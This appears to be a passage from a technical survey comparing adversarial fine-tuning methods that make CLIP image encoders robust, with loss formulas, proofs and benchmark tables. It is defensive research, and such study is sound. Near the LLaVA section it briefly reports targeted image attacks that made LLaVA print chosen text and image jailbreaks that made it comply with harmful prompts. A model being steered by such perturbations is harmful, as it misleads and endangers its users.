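| Flowers102 | 65.5 | 46.4 | 34.1 | 19.1 |
| SUN397 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 34.5 | 16.2 |
| StanfordCars | 52.0 | 31.2 | 22.2 | 8.7 |
| EuroSAT | 42.6 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 10.2 |
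| DTD | 40.6 | 30.3 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| FGVCAircraft | 20.1 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 59.6 | 43.9 | 34.1 | 19.4 |

TeCoA loses about 25 points of clean accuracy on these datasets and ends with a robust accuracy of 19%. Fine-tuning without attacks already loses about 16 of the 25 points. The comparison is rough because the first column comes from another research group, whose prompts and image processing may differ. Still, a large part of the loss seems to come from training a general model on 200 classes of small photographs, not from making it robust. The clearest case is Food101, where fine-tuning without attacks lowers accuracy from 84% to 47%.

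How much clean accuracy TeCoA appears to lose depends on the baseline. Across all 15 datasets that Zhang and colleagues held out from training, TeCoA's clean accuracy is 43.1%, about ten points below the 52.7% of the model fine-tuned without attacks, which they label "CLIP" in their results.

### What the loss leaves open

TeCoA's loss uses class names only from the training set. Waseda and colleagues argue that this makes the model overfit, and their measurements on ViT-B/16 support this mainly for clean accuracy. They compared TeCoA with FARE, which uses no labels and keeps the embeddings of attacked images near the original model's embeddings of the clean ones. On clean images, TeCoA was more accurate than FARE on ImageNet (63.3% against 50.6%) but less accurate on the 16 other datasets (43.3% against 50.3% on average). Under attack, TeCoA led by 13 points on ImageNet, but the two were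 nearly equal on the other datasets, averaging 21.8% and 22.4%.

The training loss can fail to reflect such damage because the class names may not span the whole embedding space. ViT-B/32 produces embeddings with 512 entries, and the 200 class names of Tiny-ImageNet span at most 200 of those dimensions. If fine-tuning shifts an image's embedding in a direction perpendicular to all 200 text embeddings, every cosine shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of the training classes stays the same. The name of a cat breed or aircraft type may have a component in that direction, so the same shift can change its rank. ImageNet's 1,000 names can cover more directions, but the loss still measures only how well the model separates those 1,000 classes.

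TeCoA's loss also places no limit on the length of an embedding, which cosine similarity ignores but LLaVA uses. FARE's loss, the squared distance between embeddings, penalizes a change in length. If an embedding's length doubled from 10 to 20 and its direction stayed the same, TeCoA's loss wouldn't change, while FARE's would rise from 0 to 100.

*Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (2025) argues that matching each attacked image separately to a single fixed prompt for its class misses what related images, such as altered copies of the same photograph, have in common. Other researchers kept the image side of TeCoA and changed the text.

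### QT-AFT: captions as the target of the attack

Waseda and colleagues' method, Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning (QT-AFT), replaces the class name with a description of the individual image. InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, writes the descriptions. It is told to describe each image in detail within 50 words because CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, or word pieces. It writes all the descriptions before training begins, so fine-tuning doesn't require running it.

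For a batch of N images with captions t₁, …, t_N, both the attack and the weight update use the loss

Σᵢ ( ‖φ(xᵢ′) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖² − λ · log [ exp(cos(φ(xᵢ′), ψ(tᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(φ(xᵢ′), ψ(tⱼ))/τ) ] )

Here φ₀ is the original image encoder, τ is CLIP's temperature (the inverse of the scale factor s), and λ is 10. The first term is FARE's. The second treats the captions in the batch as a temporary class list. The attack alters the image to make it match its own caption less well than the other 127, and training restores the match. At test time, the classifier still uses ordinary class names.

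To see what each kind of attack does, Waseda and colleagues attacked 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the cosine similarity between each attacked image and three references.

| Attack | Clean image | Class name | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA's, on class names | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE's, on the image embedding | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Captions only | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
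| QT-AFT's, on captions and embedding | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

Waseda and colleagues conclude that TeCoA's attack concentrates on the class name and barely affects the rest of the image's meaning. The result partly supports them, but "barely" is too strong because the attack reduces the image's similarity to the caption by about a third. QT-AFT's attack reduces caption similarity by 71%, more than any of the other attacks, and leaves class-name similarity higher than TeCoA's attack does.

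They then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two passes, using ten PGD steps at 4/255, and tested with AutoAttack on 1,000 random images per dataset. The table gives average accuracies over datasets not used for training, with 16 datasets for ViT-B/16 and 12 for the larger ViT-L/14. "QT-AFT with labels" keeps the combined loss but uses class names instead of captions. The last column leaves out PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images.

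| Model | Method | Clean | Robust | Robust without PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | TeCoA | 43.3 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | FARE | 50.3 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | QT-AFT with labels | 49.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | QT-AFT with captions | 51.6 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | TeCoA | 46.2 | 25.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | FARE | 54.5 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | QT-AFT with captions | 57.2 | 24.7 | 24.3 |

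On ViT-B/16 with the same loss, using captions instead of labels adds 2.5 points, which is the cleanest evidence for the idea. QT-AFT also has the highest robust accuracy on 12 of the 16 datasets, but on ImageNet itself its 19.6% is well below TeCoA's 32.8%.

PCAM distorts these averages. FARE classifies 48.0% of PCAM images correctly both with and without the attack, as one would expect if it gave every image the same answer, yet this counts as high robustness in the average. Without PCAM, FARE falls behind TeCoA on ViT-B/16, and QT-AFT moves from last place to first on ViT-L/14 because its PCAM accuracy drops from 60.7% on clean images to 28.4% under attack. Even then, QT-AFT leads FARE by less than one point on ViT-L/14. The ViT-L/14 comparison also uses published TeCoA and FARE weights, so the three models were not trained the same way.

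Waseda and colleagues next removed or shuffled words in the captions to test what in them matters. Average robust accuracy was 25.8% with full captions, 24.9% without function words such as "on" and "the", 24.3% without adjectives and adverbs, 24.0% with the words in random order and 23.2% without nouns. They infer that describing properties such as color and shape improves robustness beyond naming objects. But captions reduced to nouns alone gave 25.6%, almost the same as full captions. If adjectives contributed much, keeping only nouns should lower accuracy at least as much as removing only adjectives and adverbs. Differences of about a point may reflect variation between training runs.

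Two other results fit the idea better. On DTD, where the class names describe textures ("striped", "bumpy"), removing the nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%. Using a smaller captioning model, which wrote shorter captions, lowered the average from 25.8% to 24.7%.

### SAFT: several descriptions of each class

Zhang and colleagues applied TeCoA's attack to ImageNet photographs of six animal classes, lowering each image's similarity to "A photo of a {class name}". They then measured the similarity again with two methods that use class descriptions written by a language model. The attack lowered the original score on every image. The score fell for only 64.8% of the images under CuPL, which compares the image with the descriptions, and for 28.6% under WCA, which compares parts of the image with them. Under WCA, the remaining images matched their class better after the attack than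 before it.

This finding suggests that an attack on one fixed sentence partly exploits its wording, and that training on images attacked this way therefore prepares the encoder for a narrow set of changes. It is weaker evidence that richer text is safer, because an attacker who knows that a classifier uses CuPL or WCA can attack that score directly. The measurement covers only the similarity to the correct class, while the predicted label also depends on the similarity to other classes.

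Their method, Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), works in three stages.

1. A language model writes several descriptions of each class. One variant, SAFT-L, uses answers to the question "What does a {class name} look like?" The other, SAFT-M, gives GPT-4o-mini five training images per class and asks for a general description and for what distinguishes the class from others.
2. A filter ranks the descriptions by the cosine between their embeddings and the embedding of the class name, and keeps the top five. This is meant to remove errors, such as a dog described as a mythical creature with wings.
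3. The attack lowers the image's average cosine with the five descriptions, and training raises it again.

If all embeddings in the third stage have length 1, the mean cosine of an image u with M descriptions equals u · m, where m is the mean of the M text embeddings. The attack therefore pushes the image away from a single vector, as TeCoA's attack does with the embedding of one sentence, and each step takes no more computation than an attack on one description. The attack can also succeed without lowering the similarity to every description. If two descriptions both start with a cosine of 0.30, lowering one to 0.10 reduces the mean as much as lowering both to 0.20.

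In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues added the descriptions to the loss of TGA-ZSR, a successor to TeCoA that also guides the encoder's attention with text. The difference between SAFT and TGA-ZSR shows the effect of the descriptions. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 for ten passes through Tiny-ImageNet with two PGD steps per image. The table gives average percentages for the 15 datasets not used in training, with all attacks at 1/255. C&W is the Carlini-Wagner attack. PMG-AFT, from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), adds a term that keeps predictions close to the original model's.

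| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1 | 26.0 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 26.7 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6 | 31.5 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| SAFT-L | 55.3 | 35.4 | 37.5 | 30.1 |

SAFT-L leads TGA-ZSR by 3.9 points under PGD, the gain Zhang and colleagues emphasize, and by 1.2 points under AutoAttack. SAFT-L's average under PGD had a standard deviation of 1.0 point over three training runs, so the 1.2-point lead could be partly luck. On OxfordPets under AutoAttack, SAFT-L scores 36.1%, below TGA-ZSR's 39.5%.

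Some of the measurements are inconsistent. TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is 47.9% under PGD, 44.5% under C&W and 49.0% under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack should be the strongest of the three and give the lowest accuracy. Each figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lowest is the most informative. Averaging the lowest figure for each dataset gives 30.0% for SAFT-L and 28.3% for TGA-ZSR, so the descriptions account for a gain of about 1.6 points.

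The filter contributes part of the gain under PGD. Without it, SAFT-L's average robust accuracy is 33.6% instead of 35.4%. Zhang and colleagues also tried 13 templates for the sentence used for classification at test time, and SAFT-L stayed ahead of TGA-ZSR with all of them, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. This is good evidence for their claim that training on several descriptions makes the encoder less dependent on one wording, although this comparison used only PGD.

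The advantage in robustness disappears after one epoch of training on full ImageNet. PMG-AFT has the highest robust accuracy outside the training set, and SAFT is better mainly on clean images, by more than eight points. All these results are for small attack budgets. When Waseda and colleagues tested TGA-ZSR with AutoAttack at 4/255, its average robust accuracy was 10.3%, less than half of TeCoA's. A method built on TGA-ZSR's loss therefore needs its own test at that budget.

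### Training only a few parameters

The methods above change every weight of the image encoder and need a large labeled dataset. A less resource-intensive approach freezes most or all of CLIP and trains a small number of additional values. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial prompt tuning, one that learns a text prompt and one that learns a visual prompt. Both keep the image and text encoders frozen.

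*One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT), which learns the text prompt. It starts from the observation that the choice of prompt affects how well both attacks and defenses work. Prompt learning replaces the words "a photo of a" before the class name with a short sequence of vectors, which the text encoder processes as if they were words. Sixteen vectors of 512 entries, for instance, would contain 8,192 trainable numbers. During training, APT attacks each image, computes the loss on the class list and adjusts only these vectors.

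APT's experiments cover 15 datasets and four amounts of training data, from one labeled image per class to the full training set. For a dataset with 100 classes, the smallest setting uses 100 images, while ImageNet has about 1.28 million. But APT trains on images from the same dataset it is tested on, while TeCoA's gains are measured on unfamiliar datasets. APT's reported percentage gains over hand-written prompts therefore can't be ranked against TeCoA's.

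Learned text prompts are also limited because freezing the image encoder fixes the set of embeddings an attacker can reach from a given photograph. A new prompt moves the class embeddings to where attacked images are easier to separate, but if attacked images of a dog and a cat can reach the same embedding, no prompt will classify both correctly. For the original CLIP, the reachable set is large. FARE's attack at 4/255 reduces the average cosine similarity between an attacked image and its clean version to only 0.27. Text prompts should therefore help most when the frozen encoder has already been adversarially fine-tuned.

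Low-rank adapters avoid this limit because they change the encoder. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices,

W′ = W + BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows and r is small. A square matrix with 768 rows, the width of ViT-B/32's image encoder, has 589,824 entries. An adapter with r = 4 has 6,144, or about 1% as many. After training, one can add BA to W, so the finished model runs as fast as the original. AdvCLIP-LoRA trains adapters of this kind on attacked images.

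Training few parameters reduces memory use and makes overfitting to a handful of images less likely. It saves much less computation than the parameter count suggests, because a ten-step PGD attack still requires ten complete forward and backward passes through the image encoder, even if the update then changes only a few thousand parameters. In TeCoA's comparison, full fine-tuning gave better results than visual prompts whenever text guidance was available.

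Liu and colleagues report gains for their closed-loop method at 1/255 under PGD and the two-attack version of AutoAttack. The method adjusts its prompts to each input, so an attacker also has to differentiate through that adjustment. An adapter merged into the weights doesn't add this complication.

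## Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original

TeCoA's loss has no penalty for moving embeddings away from the original CLIP's. Several later methods add one. Most run a frozen copy of the original model during training and penalize differences between the two models, for example in their embeddings, their class probabilities or the image regions they associate with a class name.

### FARE: the original embedding as the target

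Schlarmann and colleagues presented FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. For each training image x, its loss is

L(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖₂²

where φ_Org is the original image encoder and φ is the encoder in training, which starts as a copy of it. PGD searches for the permitted image z whose embedding lies farthest from the original embedding of the clean image. The weight update then pulls that embedding back.

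FARE's training target is the original encoder's output for the clean image, so it needs no labels, class names or text encoder and could use any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet without its labels so that FARE and TeCoA would train on the same images.

The loss also limits how far the embeddings of clean images move, without a separate term for them, because the unaltered image is one of the permitted choices of z. The loss is therefore never smaller than ‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖₂². If it fell to zero, clean and attacked images would both have the original embedding. The choice of distance seems to matter little. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the squared ℓ2 distance with the ℓ1 norm on ViT-B/32, average zero-shot accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, with or without an attack.

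### How a small shift limits the change in cosine

Zero-shot classification uses cosines between images and texts, which FARE's loss doesn't mention. A theorem supplies the link. For any image x and text t,

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_Org(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min(2/‖φ_Org(x)‖₂, 2/‖φ(x)‖₂) · ‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖₂

To prove the bound, let u be the new embedding and v the original one. Each cosine is the inner product of the text embedding, scaled to length 1, with u/‖u‖ or v/‖v‖, so the two cosines differ by at most the distance between u/‖u‖ and v/‖v‖. That distance is at most the sum of two steps, from u/‖u‖ to v/‖u‖ and from v/‖u‖ to v/‖v‖. The first step has length ‖u − v‖/‖u‖. The second only changes the length of a vector, by |‖u‖ − ‖v‖|/‖u‖, which is also at most ‖u − v‖/‖u‖. The cosines therefore differ by at most 2‖u − v‖/‖u‖. Going through u/‖v‖ instead gives the same bound with ‖v‖ in the denominator.

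Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning shifts it by 0.1. Then no cosine can change by more than 2/10 × 0.1 = 0.02. In the dog-and-cat example, with cosines of 0.27 and 0.25, this bound doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because it allows the dog's cosine to fall by 0.02 while the cat's rises by 0.02. If the shift is below 0.05, each cosine changes by less than 0.01, so the label must stay the same.

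The theorem compares the original and fine-tuned models' embeddings of the same clean image, but its proof works for any two vectors. The proof therefore also covers the pair in FARE's loss, which is the fine-tuned model's embedding of an attacked image and the original model's embedding of the clean one. A small enough loss would guarantee that the fine-tuned model labels an attacked image correctly whenever the original CLIP labels the clean version correctly.

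Actual shifts are much too large for that guarantee to apply. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the average squared distance from the original embedding on 500 ImageNet validation images, before and after a 100-step APGD attack at 4/255. They write FARE² and TeCoA² for models trained with a budget of 2/255, and FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ for a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
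|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

The square root of 47.6 is about 6.9, so with an embedding length of 20, a realistic order of magnitude for CLIP, the theorem would allow a cosine to change by up to 0.69 on clean images. Real changes are smaller, since the bound assumes the shift is in the worst possible direction for the given text. The theorem explains why FARE should preserve zero-shot predictions, but experiments are needed to check whether it does.

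The table also shows how much TeCoA changes CLIP's embeddings of clean images. The squared distance from the original embeddings is about six times as large for TeCoA as for FARE. This comparison favors FARE, which was trained to minimize that distance on the same kind of photographs.

### Zero-shot accuracy against TeCoA

Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 with both methods, using two passes through ImageNet and ten PGD steps per image. They tested the models on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, attacking 1,000 images per dataset with APGD on the cross-entropy loss and on the targeted DLR loss. All values in the table are percentages, and the last three columns are averages over the 13 other datasets.

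| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE² | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

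FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA on unfamiliar datasets at either training budget. The difference is largest on narrow categories. On clean StanfordCars images, FARE⁴ is 63.8% accurate and TeCoA⁴ is 37.9% accurate, compared with 77.9% for the original model.

The two are closer under attack, where FARE⁴ leads TeCoA⁴ by 3.6 points at 2/255 and by half a point at 4/255. The half-point lead comes from PCAM, where FARE⁴ again appears to give every image the same answer, since its accuracy is 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under both attacks. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% and 30.9%, but FARE⁴ still leads at 2/255.

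FARE loses robustness faster than TeCoA once the attack exceeds the training budget. FARE² and TeCoA², both trained at 2/255, are nearly equal against attacks at 2/255, but TeCoA² leads by 6.5 points at 4/255. The pattern is the same on ViT-B/32 with both methods trained at 1/255. Average zero-shot robust accuracy there is 38.0% for FARE and 38.2% for TeCoA at 1/255, 20.1% and 26.6% at 2/255, and 2.9% and 9.6% at 4/255.

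Embeddings kept close to the original model's on ImageNet photographs can still shift on other kinds of images. On EuroSAT's satellite images, clean accuracy falls from 62.6% for the original model to 18.3% for FARE⁴, lower than TeCoA⁴'s 22.5%. ImageNet has few satellite images, so the training loss barely reflects the damage.

### The same encoders inside LLaVA

FARE's main purpose is to provide a robust encoder that can replace the original in LLaVA with no further training. The theorem has little bearing on this use. LLaVA uses a separate vector for each patch of the image, taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer, rather than the single embedding that CLIP compares with texts. FARE's loss covers only the single embedding. Schlarmann and colleagues report that including the patch vectors in training took more memory and computation and brought no improvement.

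They put each encoder into the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and tested it on two captioning tasks, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering tasks, TextVQA and VQAv2. The attacks used 500 images per task and a sequence of APGD runs designed for such models. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
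| TeCoA² | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE² | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

These numbers average scores from different metrics, so they are not accuracies. The question-answering tasks use the percentage of correct answers. The captioning tasks use CIDEr, which scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with human-written captions and can exceed 100. LLaVA with the original encoder scores 115.5 on COCO, so COCO has more influence on the average than any other task.

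On clean images, FARE⁴ beats TeCoA⁴ on all four tasks. Under attack, nearly all its advantage comes from captioning. At 4/255, FARE⁴ leads by 40.9 to 35.3 on COCO and by 22.8 to 19.5 on Flickr30k, but on the two question-answering tasks it averages 20.7% against TeCoA⁴'s 20.5%. TeCoA⁴ is ahead on VQAv2, by 31.7% to 30.5%. With OpenFlamingo as the surrounding model, FARE⁴ again has a clear lead on clean images (47.5 against 41.9) and a small one at 4/255 (14.3 against 13.7).

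Both methods stopped targeted attacks almost completely. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA print one of six chosen texts, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They used 25 images per text and ran 10,000 APGD iterations on each image. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time at both budgets. At 4/255, it succeeded on 3.3% of images with TeCoA², on 2.0% with FARE² and on none with TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

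The robust encoders also make LLaVA less reliable on ordinary pictures, though FARE does less damage than TeCoA. On POPE, a hallucination test that asks whether a given object is in the picture, LLaVA's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) is 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE⁴ and 72.2 with TeCoA⁴.

FARE has no advantage over TeCoA against jailbreaks, which are images optimized to make a model comply with harmful requests. With perturbations of up to 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful prompts using the original encoder, 15 using FARE⁴ and 14 using TeCoA⁴. It complied with 12 to 14 even with clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

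### Sim-CLIP: an anchor that moves

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) object to FARE's squared distance. They argue that distances become nearly uniform in high-dimensional spaces, and that an ℓ2 loss favors pixel-level similarity over meaning. The second argument does not apply to FARE, which compares embeddings rather than pixels. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2·cos, so a cosine loss differs from FARE's only in ignoring length.

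Their alternative has a Siamese design, in which one encoder processes both versions of an image. If R_p is its embedding of the attacked image and R_c its embedding of the clean one, the loss is

L = −½ · [cos(R_p, stopgrad(R_c)) + cos(R_c, stopgrad(R_p))]

Stopgrad treats its argument as a constant in gradient calculations. Hossain and Imteaj include it to prevent collapse, in which the encoder minimizes the loss trivially by giving every image the same embedding. Stopgrad can't prevent collapse in the formula as printed, because one term supplies the gradient through R_p, the other supplies the gradient through R_c, and their sum is exactly half the gradient of the plain loss −cos(R_p, R_c). Siamese methods that benefit from stopgrad usually put an extra network on one side, which breaks the symmetry.

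A larger difference from FARE is that Sim-CLIP computes both embeddings with the model being trained and uses no frozen original. If fine-tuning rotated every image embedding by the same angle, the loss would not change, but the embeddings would no longer match the texts. Only the starting point, a low learning rate and the short training keep the encoder near the original CLIP. Hossain and Imteaj used the same training setup as FARE, with ViT-L/14, ten PGD steps and two passes through ImageNet. They describe the training as unsupervised, although their formula for the attack uses the image's true label.

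Hossain and Imteaj report CIDEr scores for LLaVA on COCO at 4/255 of 90.3 with Sim-CLIP⁴, 83.5 with FARE⁴ and 75.6 with TeCoA⁴. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 40.9 for FARE⁴ in the same setting, which suggests that Hossain and Imteaj's attack was far weaker. Their scores therefore can't be compared with those in FARE's evaluation, and Sim-CLIP⁴'s lead may not hold under a stronger attack. Their zero-shot classification figures for FARE and TeCoA agree closely with the earlier ones, but Sim-CLIP⁴'s lead there is small, with an average of 24.4% over six datasets at 4/255, compared with 24.0% for FARE⁴.

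### PMG-AFT: the original model's predictions

FARE and Sim-CLIP drop the classification loss altogether. PMG-AFT, short for pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an attacked image x′,

L = L_TeCoA(x′, y) + α · KL(p(x′) ‖ p_Org(x′)) + β · KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x))

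Here p is the list of class probabilities from the model being trained, and p_Org is the list from the original model. The α term keeps the model close to the original CLIP, and the β term keeps its prediction on the attacked image close to its prediction on the clean one. Both α and β are 1.

The α term uses the original model's output on the attacked image, whereas FARE uses its output on the clean one. The original CLIP is easy to fool, and the two models are identical at the start of training, so the attack misleads both and the term is zero. As the fine-tuned model's weights change, PGD attacks built against it presumably mislead the original less often, which makes the original's predictions a more useful reference.

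*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* tests PMG-AFT on ViT-B/32, trained on Tiny-ImageNet for ten passes with two PGD steps at 1/255. Averaged over 16 datasets including Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy is 55.7% for PMG-AFT, 47.0% for TeCoA and 60.0% for the original model. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD is 32.0% for PMG-AFT and 27.0% for TeCoA. Under AutoAttack, it is 17.9% for PMG-AFT and 10.3% for TeCoA.

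The α term, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original, mainly improves accuracy on clean images. Adding it raises clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% but robust accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Most of the added robustness comes from the β term, which makes the new model consistent with itself. Then adding this term raises robust accuracy to 32.0% and lowers clean accuracy to 55.7%.

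### TGA-ZSR: attention maps

In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) observe that attacks change which parts of an image match the class name. ViT-B/32 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches and computes a vector for each. The dot product of each vector with the text embedding of the correct class gives 49 scores, which form a coarse map. On a clean photograph of an animal, the high scores may lie on its head. After an attack, they often move to the background or another object.

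Their method, TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness), penalizes such changes. If A(x) is the map from the model in training and A_Org(x) the map from the original CLIP, the loss is

L = L_TeCoA(x′, y) + α · ‖A(x′) − A_Org(x)‖₂ + β · ‖A(x) − A_Org(x)‖₂

The α term restores the map of the attacked image and the β term preserves the map of the clean one.

Yu and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet with two PGD steps at 1/255 and tested on the 16 datasets used to test PMG-AFT. Average clean accuracy is highest for FARE at 59.9%, followed by TGA-ZSR at 56.4%, PMG-AFT at 46.6% and TeCoA at 45.8%. Under 100-step PGD, FARE has the lowest average at 18.3%, compared with 42.1% for TGA-ZSR, 32.5% for PMG-AFT and 28.1% for TeCoA.

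TGA-ZSR's large lead under PGD nearly disappears under AutoAttack, where it scores 30.9% and PMG-AFT scores 30.8%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is limited against such attacks. They set β to 0.009 instead of 0.05 for this test, so the AutoAttack figure comes from a different model than the one that scored 42.1% under PGD.

The ablation raises further doubt. Adding the α term, which deals with attacked images, raises robust accuracy by only 2.3 points, but then adding the β term, which deals only with clean images, raises it by another 10.3 points under PGD. A clean-image penalty might improve robustness indirectly by preventing overfitting, but an effect this large should have been tested with AutoAttack at the same β.

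The evidence for using text is better. When Yu and colleagues replaced the text-guided maps with maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find important image regions, the model scored 45.0% on clean images and 29.5% under PGD, the same as when trained with the classification loss alone. Any benefit from the maps therefore depends on the comparison with the class name.

### AGFT: softened predictions in place of labels

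AGFT, or alignment-guided fine-tuning, also uses the original model's class probabilities, but as a replacement for the labels. Cui and colleagues argue that a label treats every wrong class as equally wrong, while the original CLIP knows that a beagle resembles a basset more than a bus. Their loss is

L = −Σₖ qₖ · log pₖ(x′)

where p comes from a softmax over s · cos(φ(x′), tₖ), and the target q from a softmax over γ · s · cos(φ_Org(x), tₖ). They set s to 180, instead of CLIP's usual 100, and γ to 0.4. The attack maximizes the same loss, so training needs a list of class names but no labels for individual images.

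The factor γ lets the new model be less confident than the original. In the dog-and-cat example, the target's scale factor is 0.4 × 180 = 72, which turns the cosine gap of 0.02 into probabilities of 81% and 19%. The new model's factor is 180, so it needs a gap of only 0.008 to match them. AGFT thus trains the encoder to keep the proportions between cosine gaps but lets every gap shrink to 40% of its original size. This closely fits the measurements on clean images, where the highest cosine exceeds the average by 0.075 in the original CLIP and by 0.029 in AGFT, a ratio of 39%.

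Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 1/255 and compared AGFT with earlier methods trained on the same dataset. The table gives results under 20-step PGD separately for ImageNet and the other 14 datasets. The last column averages over all 15.

| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD | Others, clean | Others, PGD | All, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.5 | 41.3 | 56.5 | 38.3 | 37.0 |
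| PMG-AFT | 53.6 | 35.1 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| TGA-ZSR | 71.0 | 52.8 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| AGFT | 60.1 | 45.0 | 61.4 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

AGFT has the best averages outside ImageNet, where the original CLIP scores 66.7% on clean images. It looks somewhat better under PGD than under AutoAttack, with its lead over PMG-AFT across all 15 datasets shrinking from 4.9 points to 2.7. Its advantage over TeCoA grows with the perturbation budget. When both are trained and tested at 4/255, AGFT scores 49.5% on clean images and 21.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 38.2% and 13.2% for TeCoA.

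Most of the improvement comes from replacing the labels. With γ = 1 and s = 100, which leave the original model's predictions unchanged, AGFT already reaches 61.0% on clean images and 45.1% under PGD. The chosen values of γ and s add 0.4 and 1.5 points. The method also takes little compute, since the original model processes each image only once. An epoch took 26 minutes, compared with 23 for TeCoA, 34 for PMG-AFT and 40 for TGA-ZSR.

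### The price on the training dataset

FARE and PMG-AFT are less robust than TeCoA where TeCoA is strongest. At 4/255 on ImageNet, FARE⁴ scores 33.3% and TeCoA⁴ 44.3%. With ViT-B/32 trained and tested at 1/255, FARE scores 32.9% and TeCoA 53.2%. PMG-AFT trails TeCoA by six points on ImageNet in Cui and colleagues' comparison, and the PMG-AFT paper itself reports 14.8% for PMG-AFT and 19.3% for TeCoA on Tiny-ImageNet.

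Methods that keep the fine-tuned model close to the original also preserve the original's mistakes. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and an encoder that reproduces the original embeddings can't do much better than the original on clean images. FARE² has a clean accuracy of 74.2% on ImageNet, just below the original's 74.9%, while TeCoA² reaches 80.2%.

FARE's target is also harder to reach, because the model has to recover the whole original embedding from the attacked image, even the parts that depend on fine texture that an attacker can easily erase. TeCoA can discard any detail that doesn't help to separate the training classes, including such texture. The extra information that FARE has to recover is useless on ImageNet but may distinguish two car models.

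TGA-ZSR makes the opposite trade-off when trained on ImageNet. It keeps the labels and constrains only the map for the correct class, and it has the highest clean and robust ImageNet scores in the table. On the other 14 datasets, its clean accuracy is lower than TeCoA's, although it was more than ten points higher on average after training on Tiny-ImageNet. The training data, as well as the loss, can therefore affect whether a constraint preserves the original model's abilities.

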